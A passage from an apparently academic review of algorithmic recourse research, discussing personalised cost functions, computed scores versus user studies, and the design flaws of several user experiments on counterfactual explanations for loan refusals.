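PEAR, De Toni and colleagues' method, learns from choices between whole plans. It also drops the assumption that the cost of an action is always the same. A degree, for example, can make it much easier to get a better-paid job. The cost of moving feature k from sₖ to s′ₖ is

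wₖ · |s′ₖ − sₖ| + Σ wⱼₖ · sⱼ,

where the sum runs over the features j that affect how hard feature k is to change.

In De Toni and colleagues' example, two features both have the value 1, and the plan is to raise each to 2. The weights are 1 for the first feature, 0.5 for the second and 1 for the link from the first to the second. Changing the first feature costs 1. Changing the second costs 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 if the first still has its old value, but 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 if the first has already gone up. So the plan costs 3.5 if the first feature is changed first and 2.5 if the second is. With a link of −0.2, which would suit the degree and the job, changing the second feature costs 0.3 before the first has changed and 0.1 after.

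This differs from Karimi and colleagues' model, in which a degree might itself raise the applicant's salary. In PEAR, the degree doesn't change her salary, only the effort of raising it. De Toni and colleagues chose this approach because the effect of a degree on salaries is hard to establish from data, whereas a person can say whether a degree would make a raise easier to get.

PEAR begins with a probability distribution over the weights that people might have. It then

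1. offers the person two to four plans, chosen so that her answer is likely to be informative;
2. updates the distribution after she picks one, on the assumption that cheaper plans are more likely choices;
3. moves her profile forward by the first action of the plan she picked, so that the next question starts from there;
4. repeats this up to ten times and then searches for the plan with the lowest expected cost.

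De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR on simulated users whose true weights they knew. They measured how much more PEAR's plan cost than the plan it would have found with the true weights, on a scale where 0 is no extra cost and 1 is the extra cost of a plan made for the average person. After ten questions, the extra cost ranged from 0.09, for users who saw four plans at a time and always chose the lowest-cost one, to 0.45, for users who saw two at a time and sometimes chose the higher-cost one.

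On the Adult data, PEAR's plans had an average cost of 147 for these error-prone users, against 286 for FARE, the impersonal method that PEAR extends. Another impersonal method, CSCF, averaged 154, but it found a valid plan for only 78% of users, while PEAR found one for nearly all, so CSCF's average probably covers easier cases. The links between costs mattered less than one would expect from the motivation for PEAR. When De Toni and colleagues removed all of these links from PEAR's model of costs, its average cost rose from 147 to 173 on Adult and from 100 to 107 on a credit dataset.

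The researchers calculated the simulated users' costs with the formula that PEAR assumes, and they drew the links by hand. The experiment therefore shows that PEAR can find the weights of people who fit its model. De Toni and colleagues wanted to test it on real users, but they consider this hard because participants would have to feel that a machine had treated them unfairly in a matter that affected their lives.

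Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation*, consider the whole set of cost functions that are still credible after the person's answers, rather than planning for the expected cost.

### Offering several plans instead of asking

A lender may be unable to question people before advising them. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions*, propose giving each person a set of plans, at least one of which is likely to have a low cost for that person. Their method, COLS, randomly samples many possible cost functions, finds the lowest cost of any plan in the set under each function, and chooses the set to minimise the average of these lowest costs.

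Suppose half of all applicants find a raise easy (cost 0.2) and a degree hard (0.9), and the other half find the opposite. A compromise plan, with some of each, costs everyone 0.5. If the lender can offer only one plan, the compromise is the best choice, since the raise and the degree each cost 0.55 on average. If it can offer two, it should offer the raise and the degree instead, because everyone can then choose a plan that costs 0.2.

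To draw a cost function, COLS picks a random set of features that the imagined person is willing to change, and treats changes to any other feature as impossible. It then splits a total preference score of 1 among the chosen features. The cost of a change mixes the shift in percentiles with the number of steps (going from school to a master's degree takes two). A higher preference score for a feature lowers the cost of changing it.

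Yadav and colleagues compared sets of ten plans for simulated users, counting a user as satisfied if at least one plan had a cost below 1 for that user. On the Adult data, COLS satisfied 73% of users, Ustun and colleagues' method 50% and DiCE 2%. FACE's counterfactuals were closer to the original cases than those of COLS, but its two versions satisfied only 15% and 25% of users.

The better version of FACE gave only 35% of users a possible plan, because every plan the others received required them to change a feature they were unwilling to change. COLS gave 76% of users a possible plan, and nearly all of those users were satisfied. Most of the failures thus had little to do with the size of the changes, and the comparison mainly reflects the assumption that everyone refuses to change certain features, which differ from person to person. COLS also benefited from training on costs drawn from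 the same distribution as the users' costs, although it did almost as well when Yadav and colleagues made the distributions differ.

They also asked people to compare plans from COLS with plans from Ustun and colleagues' method, without saying which was which. The judges preferred the COLS plans in 57% of cases and the other method's in 25%, and had no preference in 18%. They found 60% of the COLS plans reasonable, compared with 33% of the other method's.

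The judges were three undergraduate research assistants with a background in computer science. For each of 100 cases, they received a profile and a list of preference scores, and chose between plans as if they were that person. Their answers show that the plans from COLS fit the stated preferences better, and the judges agreed well with each other. But the preferences came from the same random procedure as in the simulations, so the study is no evidence that real applicants have preferences of this kind.

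### Testing personal costs on the people who have them

In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked people about their own preferences. They generated 100,000 artificial loan applications with five features (income, credit score, type of employment, education and loan amount) and trained a decision tree to approve or refuse them. The tree made it easy to list several counterfactuals for each refused application. The researchers discarded implausible ones, such as those that lowered a person's income.

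They compared two scores. Plain proximity is the L1 distance with range scaling. Weighted proximity also multiplies each feature's change by a weight that is higher for features that are harder to change.

In the pilot, twenty Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each saw 20 refused applications. For each application, they chose the more acceptable of two counterfactuals, one better on plain proximity and the other better on weighted proximity. The researchers guessed the weights. The workers chose the counterfactual with the better plain proximity about 64% of the time.

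Choudhury and colleagues take this as evidence against both scores. It clearly counts against their guessed weights, which did worse than chance. But the 64% isn't a general success rate for plain proximity, because the pilot included only pairs on which the two scores disagreed. Plain proximity might predict people's choices better on pairs where both scores favor the same counterfactual.

Participants' comments suggested that the weights were wrong because they did not reflect individual preferences. One participant would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than borrowed less, which the researchers had not expected. Two others ranked the features by how they felt about changing them. Both put the loan amount at the same end of the list, but one put the credit score next to it and the other put the score at the opposite end, so no single set of weights could suit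 both.

For the main study, the researchers recruited 41 people, mostly through student mailing lists and personal contacts, and interviewed each of them twice for about an hour. In the first interview, participants imagined 25 loan refusals and, for each one, chose which of two counterfactuals they would be more willing to act on. The researchers then used Rawal and Lakkaraju's method to estimate each person's weights from these choices.

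The second interview tested the weights on 15 new refusals. For each, participants chose between two counterfactuals, one with better plain proximity and one with better proximity under the participant's own weights. They chose the personally weighted one 80.2% of the time. Of the 41 participants, 31 chose it in at least 70% of their cases, and only two chose the plain one more often.

In the first interview, the same participants chose between pairs of counterfactuals, one of which was better under a common set of weights based on rankings from the pilot. Most participants chose that one only 40% to 60% of the time, so personal weights predicted choices much better than this common set did. A better common set, such as the average of the 41 participants' own weights, might still have come close to 80%. Giving participants counterfactuals fitted to someone else's weights would have shown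 how much of the improvement was personal.

The paper also leaves out a step in calculating the weights. Choudhury and colleagues estimated the strengths with a prior centred on zero, which makes them sum to zero, then reversed their signs and "normalized" them to sum to 1. Division cannot turn a sum of zero into 1, so they must have done something else, such as adding a constant, that the paper does not specify. The constant matters because it determines how much plain proximity the personal score contains, and the study compared the personal score with plain proximity. The participants' preference for the counterfactuals they saw is not in doubt, but another team could arrive at different recommendations from the same answers.

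Nine more refusals tested whether people have a maximum change they will accept for each feature. If a participant chose a raise from $5,000 to $5,500 a month over a smaller loan, the interviewer increased the higher figure to $6,000, then $6,500, and so on, until the participant switched to the smaller loan or rejected both. The limits varied between participants, who gave reasons for them. One ruled out credit scores above 780 because they would take years of punctual payments. Another could not earn over 20% more without changing jobs. The repeated increases may have encouraged people to name a limit, but these reasons are specific enough to suggest that many of the limits were real.

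A limit of this kind is hard to express as a distance. Each extra pound of income might take about the same effort up to a 20% raise, but beyond that the applicant needs a different job. A weight on income can make all raises easier or harder, but it can't make the first 20% easy and the next 1% impossible.

**Rounding.** In the last ten refusals, participants chose between exact figures, such as an income of $5,257.29, and rounded ones, such as $5,500. Choudhury and colleagues had expected people to prefer rounded figures because they are easier to think about. Participants chose the rounded figures 50.6% of the time, and those who did usually gave other reasons, such as the long-term benefit of a higher credit score. With only five features, the exact figures may not have been very hard to think about.

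### The two-stage model

Choudhury and colleagues combined the personal weights and the limits in a model of how people choose, called Acceptability and Weighted Proximity (AWP). In the first stage, a person rejects every counterfactual that exceeds her limit on any feature. In the second, she picks the remaining one with the lowest weighted proximity.

Suppose an applicant will accept changes of up to 0.10 of the range for income, 0.20 for credit score and 0.30 for the loan amount, and her weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. She has three options:

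| Option | Within her limit? | Weighted proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Raise income by 0.12 | No | 0.024 |
| Raise credit score by 0.10 | Yes | 0.050 |
| Reduce loan by 0.20 | Yes | 0.060 |

Weighted proximity alone would recommend the raise. AWP predicts that she will reject it and choose the higher credit score.

The reported accuracy of AWP is 84.4%. Choudhury and colleagues calculated it from the 369 cases they had used to find people's limits, keeping only the 32 in which the participant had turned out to accept both counterfactuals. In 27 of those, the participant had preferred the one with the lower weighted proximity. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 68% to 93%, even if we treat the cases as independent.

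Those 32 cases test only the second stage, because both counterfactuals had passed the first in every case. Removing the model's limits would therefore not have changed the result. The data also came from the study that had suggested the model, and Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy may partly reflect overfitting. They describe AWP as a 34% improvement on measures such as plain proximity, but they seem to be comparing it with the pilot, where different people chose between different pairs.

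The 80.2% figure is the better evidence for personal weights, because it comes from many more choices and the researchers had fixed the weights beforehand. But it measures what participants said they would be willing to do in an imagined situation. None of them had to earn the extra income or improve their credit score, and people can misjudge how hard that would be.

### What happens when the search respects people's limits

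Choudhury and colleagues suggest that applicants could state their limits, which the search would treat as fixed. Budde and colleagues studied the consequences in simulations where features also affect each other.

They distinguish hard constraints, which rule out acting on a feature altogether, from soft ones, which make some features more expensive than others. Someone might find it easy to raise her income, but by no more than 10%, and be able to raise her savings by 50% with great difficulty. For soft constraints, the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, each multiplied by a personal weight. Budde and colleagues propose three ways to collect this information before the search begins. People can

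- sort features into those they can and cannot change;
- also rank the changeable ones by difficulty;
- or give each changeable feature a difficulty score.

The third way has no missing constant, because the person gives each feature a number. However, it assumes that a rating of 4 means twice as much effort as a rating of 2, which is close to the kind of judgement that Rawal and Lakkaraju think people can't make reliably.

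Budde and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, since an applicant who misreports her limits only gets worse advice. That is a reasonable argument for not expecting deliberate lies, but she may still make honest mistakes, such as ruling out a new job because she underestimates her chances of getting one.

Hard constraints can substantially reduce both validity and plausibility. This is expected because each feature a person rules out changing removes some of the ways across the decision boundary, and those that remain may lead to unusual profiles. Some people are left with no recourse. Soft constraints reduce validity and plausibility less, but they don't guarantee that a plan will avoid the feature a person least wants to change.

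Personal costs can also conflict with causal efficiency. A causal method tends to favour features that affect many others, because one action can then replace several. Budde and colleagues point out that such a feature may be especially hard to change. In the first example of this section, the raise had a lower cost than saving because it also increased the applicant's savings. If £1,000 of extra income takes her more than 1.25 times as much effort as £1,000 of extra savings, saving becomes the better plan again.

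A lender that ignores personal limits may also misjudge whether its advice is fair. If two groups need the same average raise, an ordinary cost function assigns them equal costs, even if many people in one group cannot get a raise. Budde and colleagues found that accounting for individual constraints can reveal differences between social groups in the cost and plausibility of recourse.

### Language models as substitute judges

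Learning costs from comparisons takes many answers. Five features form 10 pairs, but 20 features form 190, and the number grows further if the questions include changes of different sizes. Choudhury and colleagues needed an hour with each participant to collect 25 choices.

Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, propose replacing human labels with labels from large language models, which they prompt with a description of what a cost should capture. They also introduce four metrics for checking whether popular cost functions meet the minimal requirements for a meaningful distance. Methods built on the Bradley–Terry model performed best, but only with the additional labels from language models, and Kenny and colleagues recommend this combination in practice.

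Minimal requirements can rule out a bad cost function but can't identify the right one for a person. Any sensible cost should be zero when nothing changes and grow with the size of a raise. Plain L1 distance meets both requirements whether a permanent contract counts as much as £8,000 of income or £100,000.

Labels from a language model could help with the exchange rate, since they can reflect that a doctorate usually takes more effort than a new phone number, which the spread of the data does not show. But unless the model is given an applicant's circumstances, its labels can only reflect what is hard for people in general. It has no more information about the medical bills in De Toni and colleagues' example than the bank has. The labels might therefore work better as a starting point for a method such as PEAR, which can begin with an estimate for the whole population and correct it by asking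 the applicant a few questions.

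## Scoring explanations without people, or testing them on people

Choudhury and colleagues interviewed 41 people twice to find out which counterfactuals they would act on. Most papers that propose a new search method have no participants and report only computed scores.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes a popular division of evaluations into three types. Functionally grounded evaluations use only computed scores. Human-grounded evaluations give people a simplified task, such as rating an explanation, and application-grounded evaluations have the intended users do the real task. The two types that involve people cost more, and *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024), a review of 73 papers, reports no consensus on whether user evaluation is crucial.

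### The case for computed scores

Anyone with the same code and data can repeat a computed evaluation and get the same result. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, compares 14 methods on 18 datasets, which makes 252 combinations. Testing each combination on 30 people would take 7,560 participants, and every new method would need another 540.

User studies have drawbacks besides their size. Domnich, Välja and colleagues point out in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) that experts are hard to recruit and that people differ widely in what they consider a reasonable explanation, so results may not repeat. Most studies also record only a few measures, such as satisfaction and trust. In the paper's own survey, 206 people took an average of 42 minutes each to rate 30 counterfactuals, or about 144 hours in total.

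Researchers can measure some properties of a method without participants, including whether its counterfactuals change the classifier's decision, how long it takes to run, and whether any of its counterfactuals require a person to become younger. Asking people about these would only add errors.

It is less clear which scores to use beyond validity. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds no clear guidelines for the individual measures, and notes that papers introducing a new method generally show that it outperforms earlier ones on selected metrics. A researcher who can choose among ten scores will often find a few on which the new method does better.

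A shared benchmark prevents this by fixing the scores in advance, but its designers still have to choose them. *CEL* weights the numerical and categorical parts of its distance by the number of features of each kind, so how much a categorical change counts relative to a numerical one depends on how many columns of each kind the dataset has.

### The case for testing on people

In 2020, Verma and colleagues called a user study the "gold standard" but found none in the 39 papers they collected. Those papers used proxies such as distance to measure how easy a counterfactual was to act on, and Verma and colleagues warned that such proxies might not match people's own judgments of how easy it was.

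Keane and colleagues (2021) made the most detailed case for user testing, in a survey of 100 counterfactual methods. Of the 117 papers they examined, 36 (31%) reported some kind of user study. Many of these tested counterfactuals in general, often by comparing them with giving no explanation. Only 25 papers (21%) tested a specific method on users, and only 7 of the 100 methods had been compared with another method in a user study.

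Later papers often cite the 21% as the share with any user evaluation (e.g. Choudhury and colleagues). The 7% is the share that, in Delaney and colleagues' words, "competitively test alternative algorithms".

The survey lists five deficits in how researchers evaluate counterfactuals:

1. **Users.** Few researchers test their methods on people, and many of the existing studies have too few participants or poor statistics.
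2. **Plausibility.** Researchers call their counterfactuals plausible without asking anyone. The evidence is often circular, as when a method designed to stay close to the data gets a good score for being close to the data. Distance is no safeguard either, since a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to one with 2 rooms but makes no sense.
3. **Sparsity.** Researchers agree that few features should change but not on how few. Some papers allow one or two, and one allows 8 to 30. In early experiments at the University of Ulm, people preferred two or three changes to one.
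4. **Coverage.** Only 22% of the methods came with figures on how often they produce a good counterfactual across a set of cases, and the papers defined this differently.
5. **Comparison.** Only 40 of the 100 methods had been compared with any alternative, even by computed scores, and some of those alternatives were variants of the same method.

Keane and colleagues wanted to keep computed scores and proposed a standard set of them, including L1 and L2 distance and coverage. They also proposed user studies to establish which distance best matches people's judgements and how many changes people can follow.

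These counts are now five years old. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) made a much larger one, covering explainable AI in general, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers in a literature database and read the 253 whose titles or abstracts mentioned something like "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Only 128 papers, 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people.

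The true share is probably a good deal higher, because the search combined words such as "user" and "human" with words such as "test", "trial" and "interview", but not with "study". A paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" would have been counted as having no user test. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five evaluated its method with users. That review is a better guide to how common such tests are, though it too covers all kinds of explanation.

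Some of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not report the number of participants, and some relied on two or three experts. Many either asked people little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. Such studies are little better evidence of usefulness than a computed score.

Scoring explanations without people is compatible with testing them on people. *Position* (2026), which calls for firmer foundations in explainability research, praises work on counterfactuals for having a precise objective, which is to find a minimal and feasible change that alters the prediction. Its checklist for new papers also includes whether the researchers tested the method with people in its intended setting.

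### When a score can replace a behavioural study

A computed score is useful as a proxy measure if it leads to the same choice between methods as a behavioural study would. For this, it has to

- predict the outcome of interest, which may be understanding, willingness to act or success;
- do so within each task where people will rely on it;
- and still do so for methods that were optimised for that score.

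A score can meet the first condition for one outcome and fail it for another. For example, the number of changed features might predict how easily an applicant remembers her counterfactual but not whether she gets the loan.

When researchers pool data from different tasks, they can easily miss whether shorter distances go with better understanding within each task. Suppose people predict a loan classifier's decisions correctly 80% of the time after seeing counterfactuals with an average distance of 1. For a medical classifier, the average distance is 5 and people are right 60% of the time. In the pooled data, shorter distances go with better understanding. But the medical task may be harder, and distance may make no difference within either task. The correlation would then not help a bank choose between two methods for explaining loans.

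The third condition matters because optimising a score can break a correlation that held before. Suppose a refused applicant has 91 valid counterfactuals. Ten lie at each whole-number distance from 2 to 10, and each of these takes as many months to carry out as its distance. The last has a distance of 1 but requires her to stay at her current address for another 20 months. Its distance is small because time at an address varies widely between people, which makes the divisor large.

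Across all 91, the correlation between distance and months is about 0.75. Researchers who tested a random sample could reasonably conclude that nearer counterfactuals are quicker to carry out. Now compare two methods:

| Method | Average distance | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a valid counterfactual at random | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Picks the nearest | 1 | 20 |

The second method scores far better on distance, but its advice takes over three times as long to follow. The correlation was real, but searching for the smallest distance leads to the one exception. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

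Something similar may explain why Van Looveren and Klaise's method did best on IM1 and worst on Moran's I in Kareem and colleagues' experiments with digits.

A test of a proxy therefore has to include counterfactuals from methods that optimise it, and researchers need to repeat the test when stronger optimisers appear. Such tests are rare because researchers typically use computed scores and human evaluations separately, as Liedeker, Ell and colleagues observe in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026).

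### Training language models to rate like people

Domnich and colleagues propose a compromise in which people rate a set of counterfactuals once and a language model learns to predict their ratings. The model can then rate new counterfactuals with little extra effort.

The researchers prepared 30 scenarios from the output of counterfactual methods on datasets such as Adult, and altered some to get a wider range of good and bad explanations. In one, a 31-year-old divorced woman with a high-school education works 20 hours a week, and would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. The 206 participants rated every scenario for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities: feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, understandability, fairness and complexity. "Trust" here meant the belief that the suggested changes would produce the desired outcome. The researchers excluded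 ten people whose answers looked unreliable.

For each scenario and quality, they averaged the remaining 196 ratings and classed the result as low, medium or high. They used 80% of the resulting 240 items for training and 20% for testing. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Without training on the ratings, the best model, GPT-4, was right 63% of the time. After training, two of Meta's Llama 3 models reached 85%.

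In that test, the models had already seen the same scenarios during training, paired with other qualities. People who give a scenario a high rating for one quality tend to do so for others, which makes the missing ratings easier to guess. A stricter test used six scenarios that the models had never seen. The best model's accuracy was then 81%, but it varied greatly between qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
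|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 92% | 100% |
| Fairness | 67% | 100% |
| Satisfaction | 50% | 88% |
| Consistency | 83% | 88% |
| Complexity | 42% | 83% |
| Completeness | 33% | 75% |
| Feasibility | 54% | 67% |
| Trust | 50% | 50% |

Each percentage comes from only six scenarios, averaged over four runs. The perfect score for understandability is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had worded every scenario clearly. No scenario's average rating was below 3.9 out of 6, so "low" was never the right answer.

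The results were worst for trust and feasibility, which matter most to someone deciding whether to follow the advice. Domnich and colleagues suggest it is often unclear whether a change of category, such as a new degree, is feasible or would have the desired effect.

An average rating can also hide differences between people. When the researchers trained the model on one person's ratings at a time, it predicted about 90% of the answers for three participants but only 66% for a fourth. They regard this result as tentative.

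Newer language models may well predict ratings more accurately, but their predictions are still a proxy and can fail in the same way as distance. Domnich and colleagues warn that optimising explanations for a model's predicted ratings could amount to "gaming" it. If a search method tried thousands of counterfactuals and kept the one with the highest predicted rating, it would tend to pick one that the model overrates. The 81% accuracy was measured on scenarios not selected in this way.

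### Which qualities go with satisfaction

Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed the same data again in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* to find which of the seven qualities predict overall satisfaction. They fitted a linear regression to 5,880 sets of ratings, one per participant per scenario. Together, the qualities accounted for about 76% of the variance in satisfaction.

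Trust and feasibility were the strongest predictors of satisfaction. With the other ratings held constant, one extra point for either went with 0.36 more points of satisfaction. The figure for completeness was 0.17, and fairness added almost nothing. The other five qualities alone still accounted for 58% of the variance, because the ratings are so strongly correlated.

Satisfaction also rose slightly when people rated an explanation as more complex. On average they found the scenarios a little too simple, which is some evidence against always preferring the sparsest counterfactual.

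The overlap makes it hard to tell what causes satisfaction. The same person gave all eight ratings of a scenario, one after another. Someone who liked the explanation as a whole may have rated it as feasible for that reason, and the regression results would look much the same. Domnich and colleagues think that people form a general impression of an explanation. Making a counterfactual more feasible might therefore raise satisfaction by less than the figure of 0.36 suggests.

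Participants in the study didn't have to follow the advice themselves, so they could rate a bachelor's degree as feasible for the woman in the scenario without having to pay the fees or find the time. High trust meant only that they believed the change would work. The researchers had altered some counterfactuals by hand, so those may not have been valid for the classifier they came from. Every participant could rate "If you earned more, you would get the loan" highly for trust, feasibility and satisfaction, even if the bank's classifier would still reject the applicant.

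Predicting how people will rate an explanation is thus a different task from predicting what they will do or achieve with it. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and Peters, 2026) reviewed 107 experimental user studies because it was still unclear how explanations affect people's perceptions and how those perceptions affect real outcomes. Ratings measure perceptions. To find out whether they predict outcomes, researchers have to record both how people rate an explanation and what the same people manage to do with it.

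## Do distance and the other scores predict what people say?

Two teams have compared computed scores with people's answers about the same counterfactuals. Tominaga and colleagues asked 362 people in Japan about plans for reversing a refused car loan, and checked whether the answers depended on distance. In a March 2026 paper, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals and compared the ratings with seven scores, including distance, sparsity and several measures of plausibility. Both teams concluded that the scores predict people's opinions poorly. The data support part of that conclusion, but weaknesses in both designs affect how to interpret the results.

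### A refused car loan

Tominaga and colleagues recruited employed people who planned to buy a car, had no existing loans and earned less than ¥10 million a year. Participants imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income. They filled in a profile of 16 items, including education, job title, years of service, working hours, English test score and use of LinkedIn. About two weeks later, they learned that an AI system had turned them down. They then saw five plans for getting approval. Each plan showed their own profile beside an "ideal" one and highlighted the differences.

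The researchers took the ideal profiles from their survey of 4,057 other workers. For each participant, they looked for workers who earned at least a third more and left out profiles the participant could not reach, such as one with a lower degree. From the rest they picked the one with the fewest differences, the one with the smallest L1 distance and three at random. Some plans therefore contained a single change and others ten or more.

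For each plan, participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 (strongly no) to 7 (strongly yes). The first was whether the plan was a reasonable explanation for the refusal, and Tominaga and colleagues call this rating acceptance. The second was whether they would carry out the plan to get the loan. The researchers removed 72 plans that contained a change the participant had called impossible, which left 1,738 answers to each question.

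They then fitted a curve to the ratings. In simplified form, the model is

rating = (the participant's own level) + (a smooth curve in distance) + (the participant's own slope) · distance + error.

The analysis allows for people who rate everything low and for people who react to distance more strongly than others. In the results below, F is larger when the curve accounts for more of the variation in ratings, and p is the probability of an F at least that large if distance made no difference.

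| Question | Score | F | p | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Sparsity | 0.00 | 1.00 | Flat |
| Acceptance | Proximity | 0.89 | 0.347 | Flat |
| Willingness to act | Sparsity | 18.46 | below 0.001 | Falls, then flat |
| Willingness to act | Proximity | 20.81 | below 0.001 | Falls, then flat |

On a scale where 4 was neutral, the average rating was about 3.3 for acceptance and 2.6 for willingness to act. So people tended to find the plans slightly unreasonable as explanations and did not want to carry them out.

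An F of 0.00 means that the best-fitting line was almost perfectly level on average, although a p-value of 1.00 doesn't prove that distance is irrelevant to acceptance. Individual participants' slopes differed significantly, which implies that some found shorter plans more reasonable and others found longer ones more reasonable.

The participants' comments suggest why short plans did no better. One person was told that teleworking two to four hours a day, instead of up to two, would have got them the loan. They wrote "Almost same" and gave the explanation the lowest possible rating. Another, whose plan changed only their education, from junior college to university, asked "That's it?" Long plans could be more convincing. A participant whose ideal profile was that of a company president gave the explanation 7 out of 7, because "The career is too different".

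### The income rule that nobody saw

Participants were right to doubt the short plans. The fictional bank refused any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income, and every application in the scenario was for a third of income, so every applicant was rejected. Tominaga and colleagues did not tell participants about this rule or include income in the profiles.

A participant who earns ¥4.8 million and asks for ¥1.6 million, for example, can borrow at most ¥1.2 million. She can get approval by earning ¥6.4 million or by borrowing ¥400,000 less, but her five plans include neither change. The person in the nearest ideal profile may telework more than she does, but would get the loan because of a higher income, which the plan doesn't show. If she teleworks more and reapplies on the same terms, the bank will refuse her again. The plans varied in proximity and sparsity, but none of the changes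 they showed were valid.

The researchers left income out of the profiles because every plan would otherwise have included a raise, and people might have reacted to the raise instead of to the number of changes. That is a real difficulty, but leaving income out broke the link between the size of a plan and the reason for the refusal. When a search method returns a counterfactual with one change, that change is enough to alter the classifier's decision. In this experiment, a plan had one change because some better-paid worker happened to resemble the participant in 15 of 16 respects, and the remaining difference could be anything, even the use of LinkedIn.

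Long plans suffer less from this problem. Someone who differs from the participant in ten respects is more likely to have a senior job and many years of service, which tend to go with a higher income, so a long plan gives some indication of the real reason for the refusal. If people like explanations to be both short and relevant, the two preferences would have worked against each other here and could have produced a level line.

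The wording of the questionnaire may also have favored the long plans. Before each plan, respondents read that the AI was proposing plans "with minimal change costs", although the researchers had picked three of the five at random. An applicant who believes she would need at least ten changes to succeed will conclude that she fell far short, so the refusal will seem reasonable to her.

Real applicants don't know the bank's rule either, so a bank whose model really did depend on telework hours would probably meet the same disbelief. But most lenders' counterfactuals would mention income, debt or the size of the loan, and the experiment didn't show people any plans of that kind. Its result on acceptance therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Tominaga and colleagues draw, namely that resembling an accepted customer does not by itself make an explanation convincing. It is still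 unclear whether people prefer a small change to a large one when both would reverse the decision. A new experiment could test this by including income and varying the bank's threshold, so that some participants need a 5% raise and others a 50% one.

There is some evidence that relevance was the problem. In *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection*, Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima (2025) used data from a user study with a loan scenario to test a distance that rules out changes to features irrelevant to the decision. Minimising this distance gave more acceptable plans. Of the several ways they tried to identify irrelevant features, including correlations with the decision, asking people worked particularly well. That result may be partly circular, since a person who calls LinkedIn irrelevant is unlikely to accept an explanation based on it.

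Acceptance also depends on what people thought of the decision before they saw a plan. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2026) ran another car-loan experiment, with 534 people, reported in *AIの判定に対する初期の受容態度がアルゴリズミック・リコースにおけるユーザ認識に及ぼす影響* (a Japanese-language paper on initial attitudes to AI decisions). Participants who rejected the decision at the outset later found the recourse less reasonable and less feasible, and had a more negative attitude to the decision at the end. Some became more accepting when a plan seemed realistic or seemed to explain the bank's criteria.

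An acceptance rating therefore partly measures how someone feels about the refusal. Those feelings may help explain why the average rating in the 2024 experiment was below neutral. They can't easily explain the flat line, because each participant rated several plans of different lengths and the model allowed for how high or low each person tended to rate.

### Does the result on action survive?

The hidden rule is less of a problem for the result on willingness to act, because participants didn't know that the plans would fail, and a change takes the same effort whether or not it works. Their comments were about effort. One would change working hours "in a heartbeat", while another, faced with 11 changes, wrote that there was too much to do and it would take too much time and money. People who disbelieved a short plan were presumably less willing to follow it, which would have lowered the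 curve at short distances, but the curve was still highest there.

The size of the effect may depend on how easy the short plans were, and some required almost nothing. One asked a participant to take an English test and get any score in the lowest band. Another required only more years of service, and the participant said they just had to "wait a little". Valid recourse under the bank's rule would have been much harder. The participant with an income of ¥4.8 million needs a raise of a third, which is also a single change. On the survey's 20-bracket income scale, this raise is two steps out of 19, a distance of about 0.11, compared with 0.14 for taking the English test. If the profiles had included income, the nearest plan could have been one that hardly anyone could carry out, and the curve might have looked quite different at short distances.

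The flat part of the curve probably reflects the limits of the scale as much as participants' views. The average answer was already between "no" and "slightly no", and someone who would refuse to make six changes has little room to refuse twelve more strongly. The flat part therefore doesn't show that twelve changes seem no harder than six.

Only 4% of the plans contained a change that the participant marked as impossible, which is surprisingly few given that a plan could require an ordinary employee to become a company president. Participants answered "yes" or "no" to whether each change was *impossible*, and they may have misread the question. The analysis may therefore still include plans that participants thought they could not carry out, and these would tend to be the long ones.

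Tominaga and colleagues recommend firm upper limits on distance. This follows from the level part of the curve, where further increases in distance made no difference to the answers. At shorter distances, however, willingness still fell as distance grew, so a method that only enforced a limit would ignore the range in which distance predicted the answers. Search methods that minimise distance mostly work in that range. The experiment gives their designers some evidence that people are more willing to act on smaller changes, but no evidence that people find them better explanations.

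Participants in the experiment rated the plans poorly on average, but they rated the short ones highest on willingness to act, and their complaints about excessive demands concerned the long ones. Choudhury and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they report that participants rated counterfactuals optimised for proximity and sparsity poorly and described them as unrealistic or undesirable. In their own pilot, the 20 participants also favoured sparsity, choosing the sparser of two counterfactuals in about 69% of cases, slightly more often than they chose the closer one. However, the researchers had selected those pairs for a different purpose.

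### Eighty-five counterfactuals and seven scores

Distance is only one of the scores in use. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues tested seven, using counterfactuals produced by a single search method. They sampled 30 counterfactuals from data on mushrooms, 30 from data on obesity and 25 from data on heart disease, keeping about the same spread of scores as in the method's full output. Each participant rated 12 counterfactuals, and about 24 people rated each one.

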